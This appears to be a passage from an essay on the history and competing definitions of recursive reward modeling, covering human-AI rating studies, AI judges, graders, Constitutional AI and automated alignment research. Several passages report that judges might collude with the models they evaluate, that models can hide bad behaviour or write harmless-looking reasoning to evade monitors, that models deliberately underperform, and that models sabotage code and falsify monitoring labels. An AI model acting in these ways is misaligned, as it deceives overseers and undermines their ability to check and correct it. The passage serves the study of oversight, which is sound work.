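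The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters recruited online and 80.6% for a majority vote among several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the AI's verdict where it was confident and the human verdict for the rest. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, although that figure is probably a little too high because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

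They then tried nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, each with a different group of raters. The table gives individual raters' accuracy with three of these kinds of help. The figure marked with an asterisk is calculated from the other figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Sentences the AI got right | Sentences the AI got wrong |
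|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45%* |
| Two opposing AI arguments | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Search results and quotations, which left raters to reach their own conclusions, were the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, and they did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Arguments for both sides may have failed because they were twice as long as any other form of help and because nobody had trained the AI to write them.

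Jain and colleagues repeated the test of search results and quotations with a larger group, so that they could take majority votes. Combining these assisted votes with the AI's confident verdicts gave the right answer 91.3% of the time. Some of the gain over the earlier 89.3% may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, the accuracy of unassisted individuals had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and search results and quotations did not significantly improve it further. Adding the AI's verdicts and confidence made people significantly less accurate.

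*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar finding by Xu and colleagues (2026). In their experiment on nine tasks, showing people the model's answers made them rely on it too much on the items where it was least confident. In both studies, the main limit was how the researchers divided the work and designed the help, not how accurate people were on their own.

These results matter for recursive reward modeling because its assistants have to keep improving people's judgments from one step to the next. In Jain and colleagues' study, the best help stopped working once people knew the task better, even though the sentences were no harder. The AI also judged about 85% of the sentences alone, so it replaced people more than it helped them. Reward modeling played only a small part. A reward model trained on human preferences chose which of the AI's 50 attempts raters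 saw, but the researchers did not train another model on the raters' verdicts.

### The previous model as judge

Shah and colleagues expect even assisted human oversight to be too expensive to apply to every action a powerful model takes. They propose using cheaper AI judges for most of the oversight, both in training and after release. A judge might be a reward model or a language model with written instructions, and it should request better guidance when its uncertainty is high.

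A developer can make sure that the judge is safe by using the previous generation of its AI, which it has already aligned, to judge the new one. Shah and colleagues call this "bootstrapping". It has the same structure as the induction argument in the 2018 paper, in which each aligned agent leads to an aligned successor, but the older model gives its own verdict instead of helping a person reach one. Mistakes can still pass from one generation to the next, and there is no person at each step who could notice them.

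A misaligned judge could also deliberately ignore bad behavior. Shah and colleagues point out that it would have to do this reliably. If it reported a kind of bad behavior only half the time, training would probably still discourage that behavior. Developers can therefore test a judge by slightly altering real outputs to plant failures and checking whether it reports them. OpenAI's contractors planted bugs in a similar way to train CriticGPT. The test can fail if the judge can tell planted failures from real ones, or if the judge and the model it evaluates coordinate on some feature that the planted examples lack. It also covers only failures that the developer has thought of.

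### OpenAI's graders and code reviewers

CriticGPT wrote comments for a human rater to consider. OpenAI's more recent RL training also uses graders, language models that read a transcript of another model's work and score it. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, explains that these scores help determine the reward. People can influence a grader by choosing and instructing it, but the grader judges the transcript in place of the rater.

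Redwood's review concerns an accident at OpenAI in which some graders also scored models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while it works. OpenAI tries to avoid this because it reads chains of thought to detect misbehavior, and a model whose reasoning affects its reward can learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. OpenAI presented evidence that the accident had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

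In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues similarly warn that developers may not want to train a model against its monitor, because the model could learn to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it. Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector had failed in this way.

Recursive reward modeling has no separate monitor that is kept out of training. The assistants report what they detect to a person, whose judgment becomes part of the reward, so the new agent trains against everything its assistants can detect. This is the method's purpose, but it leaves developers with no independent way to check whether the agent has learned to evade the assistants. A laboratory could train with recursive reward modeling and keep other monitors out of training.

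AI code review can help a person judge code or replace that person. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) lists "agentic code review" as one layer of defense, along with safety training, behavioral testing and monitoring of chains of thought. If the AI reviewer comments on a change and a programmer decides whether to accept it, the programmer is judging with help, as with CriticGPT. If another agent fixes the code in response and nobody reads the comments, the reviewer has replaced the person. Even when a programmer decides, the decision would have to be used to train a reward model to count as a step of recursive reward modeling.

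### Anthropic's written principles and automated researchers

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses AI feedback in place of some human judgments. It calls its method Constitutional AI. The textbook section *Learning from feedback* describes how it works, starting with a model that has already learned from human feedback to be helpful:

1. The model answers harmful requests, such as one for advice on building bombs. It criticizes each answer according to a written principle and revises it, and further training teaches it to write answers more like the revisions.
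2. The revised model writes pairs of answers, and an AI chooses the better one according to a principle such as "Choose the least threatening or aggressive response."
3. Anthropic combines these AI preferences about harmlessness with human preferences about helpfulness, and uses them for RL.

People write the principles and supply the comparisons for helpfulness, but a model judges harmlessness. According to the textbook, models trained this way were significantly less harmful than models trained with RLHF and about as helpful. People can usually tell whether an answer is threatening or contains instructions for a bomb, so this result shows that AI feedback can save human labor, but not that it works on tasks people cannot judge.

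The 2018 proposal relied on models learning people's intentions from their judgments. Anthropic instead writes down some of its intentions as principles and relies on the model to interpret them. The company can inspect and edit these principles more easily than thousands of comparisons, but a model that misunderstands a principle will give the wrong feedback every time the principle applies.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described AI agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on the results, the kind of automated research that OpenAI's plans had aimed for. The agents worked on weak-to-strong training, the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied at OpenAI. Anthropic reports that they outperformed human researchers, and concludes that automating "this kind of research is already practical".

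The agents replaced people at doing the research rather than helping people judge it. Weak-to-strong training is convenient to automate because researchers can measure success, as Burns and colleagues did. An agent can try many methods and keep the best, and people can check the result without following every idea behind it. This is good evidence that agents can make progress on a problem with a clear score. Alignment research also includes questions without one, such as whether a safety argument is sound, and OpenAI had wanted recursive reward modeling for this kind of work.

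Two other Anthropic results show why people would still need to check automated researchers. In March 2025, Anthropic reported that models could deliberately do poor work on machine learning experiments without simple AI monitors detecting it. In July 2026, it published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels for AI monitoring. A laboratory that uses models to judge other models depends on such labels, and false ones could mislead every evaluator trained on them.

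### Four meanings of one name

While laboratories changed how they evaluate models, other writers changed the definition of recursive reward modeling. The differences between the definitions are easiest to see with the 2018 example of an agent that writes novels.

Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes recursive reward modeling as using AI to help people evaluate AI. This matches the 2018 proposal, in which a person judges a novel, for example, with an AI assistant's help. The description also covers a single critique model with no second step, much like OpenAI's use of the term in 2022.

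In their September 2026 survey, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues define recursive reward modeling as "hierarchies of reward models", in which a higher-level model supervises each one and human judgment ultimately grounds the whole. For the novel, this would mean that one model scores the book and another supervises the scoring, with people involved only indirectly. In the 2018 proposal, people give feedback at every level, and reward models only learn to predict that feedback. Syed and colleagues come closer to the proposal when they add that the method delegates parts of the judgment to learned evaluators. They also consider it too early to rank the method against debate or against feedback on individual steps of reasoning.

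*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on scalable oversight, similarly defines recursive reward modeling as increasingly capable reward models providing feedback to other models. This definition keeps the idea that each round supports a more capable one, but omits the people being helped.

*Learning from feedback* gives yet another account of recursive reward modeling, as dividing a complex task into simpler subtasks and training agents to perform them. For a novel, one agent might write the dialogue, another the descriptions, and a third might put them together. The 2018 proposal instead divides the work of judging the novel. Leike had corrected the same misunderstanding in the 2018 forum thread.

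Google DeepMind's own plan is close to the textbook's version. Shah and colleagues describe agents that learn to solve simpler subproblems and then help solve harder ones, and they write that the difficulty is deciding what the subproblems should be. This description is partly right, since the 2018 paper did let assistants solve smaller problems that a person had separated out. But the paper's main answer was that the assistant should help evaluate the next agent.

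Which experiments count as recursive reward modeling depends on how the term is defined. If it means dividing a task into parts, OpenAI's book summaries were a full demonstration. If it means a hierarchy of reward models, a laboratory could claim to use it even if no person ever saw an assistant's work. Meeting either definition would not show whether AI help lets people judge a more capable agent, or whether that agent can then help them judge another.

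Some papers use the name without describing any procedure. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (2025), on reward signals for reasoning models, lists recursive reward modeling, debate and Constitutional AI as oversight methods that its approach could support. Its own method combines automatic checks of answers with scores for the reasoning process, and is meant to reduce the need for human supervision. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* cites the 2018 paper for the general aim of using AI to extend human judgment. The 2018 paper did propose this, but the aim is much broader than recursive reward modeling.

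### What became of the agenda

Jain and colleagues list recursive reward modeling, along with iterated amplification, among the techniques that researchers have "proposed but not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". They discuss CriticGPT separately, as an example of an AI critic, although OpenAI's researchers had called the same kind of critique the first step of recursive reward modeling. The two laboratories can therefore agree on what researchers have done and still disagree on whether anyone has begun to test the method.

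Leike's description of his own work had also changed by March 2025. On his homepage, Leike, then co-leader of the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, still described the problem from 2018 of training AI to follow people's intentions on "tasks that are difficult for humans to evaluate directly". He wrote that his team was studying how to align an automated alignment researcher and working on "scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and robustness to jailbreaks". He listed the 2018 paper among his selected publications but did not describe his research as "recursive reward modeling". He may still have counted the method as part of scalable oversight, as he had in 2023, but he no longer presented it as the main direction.
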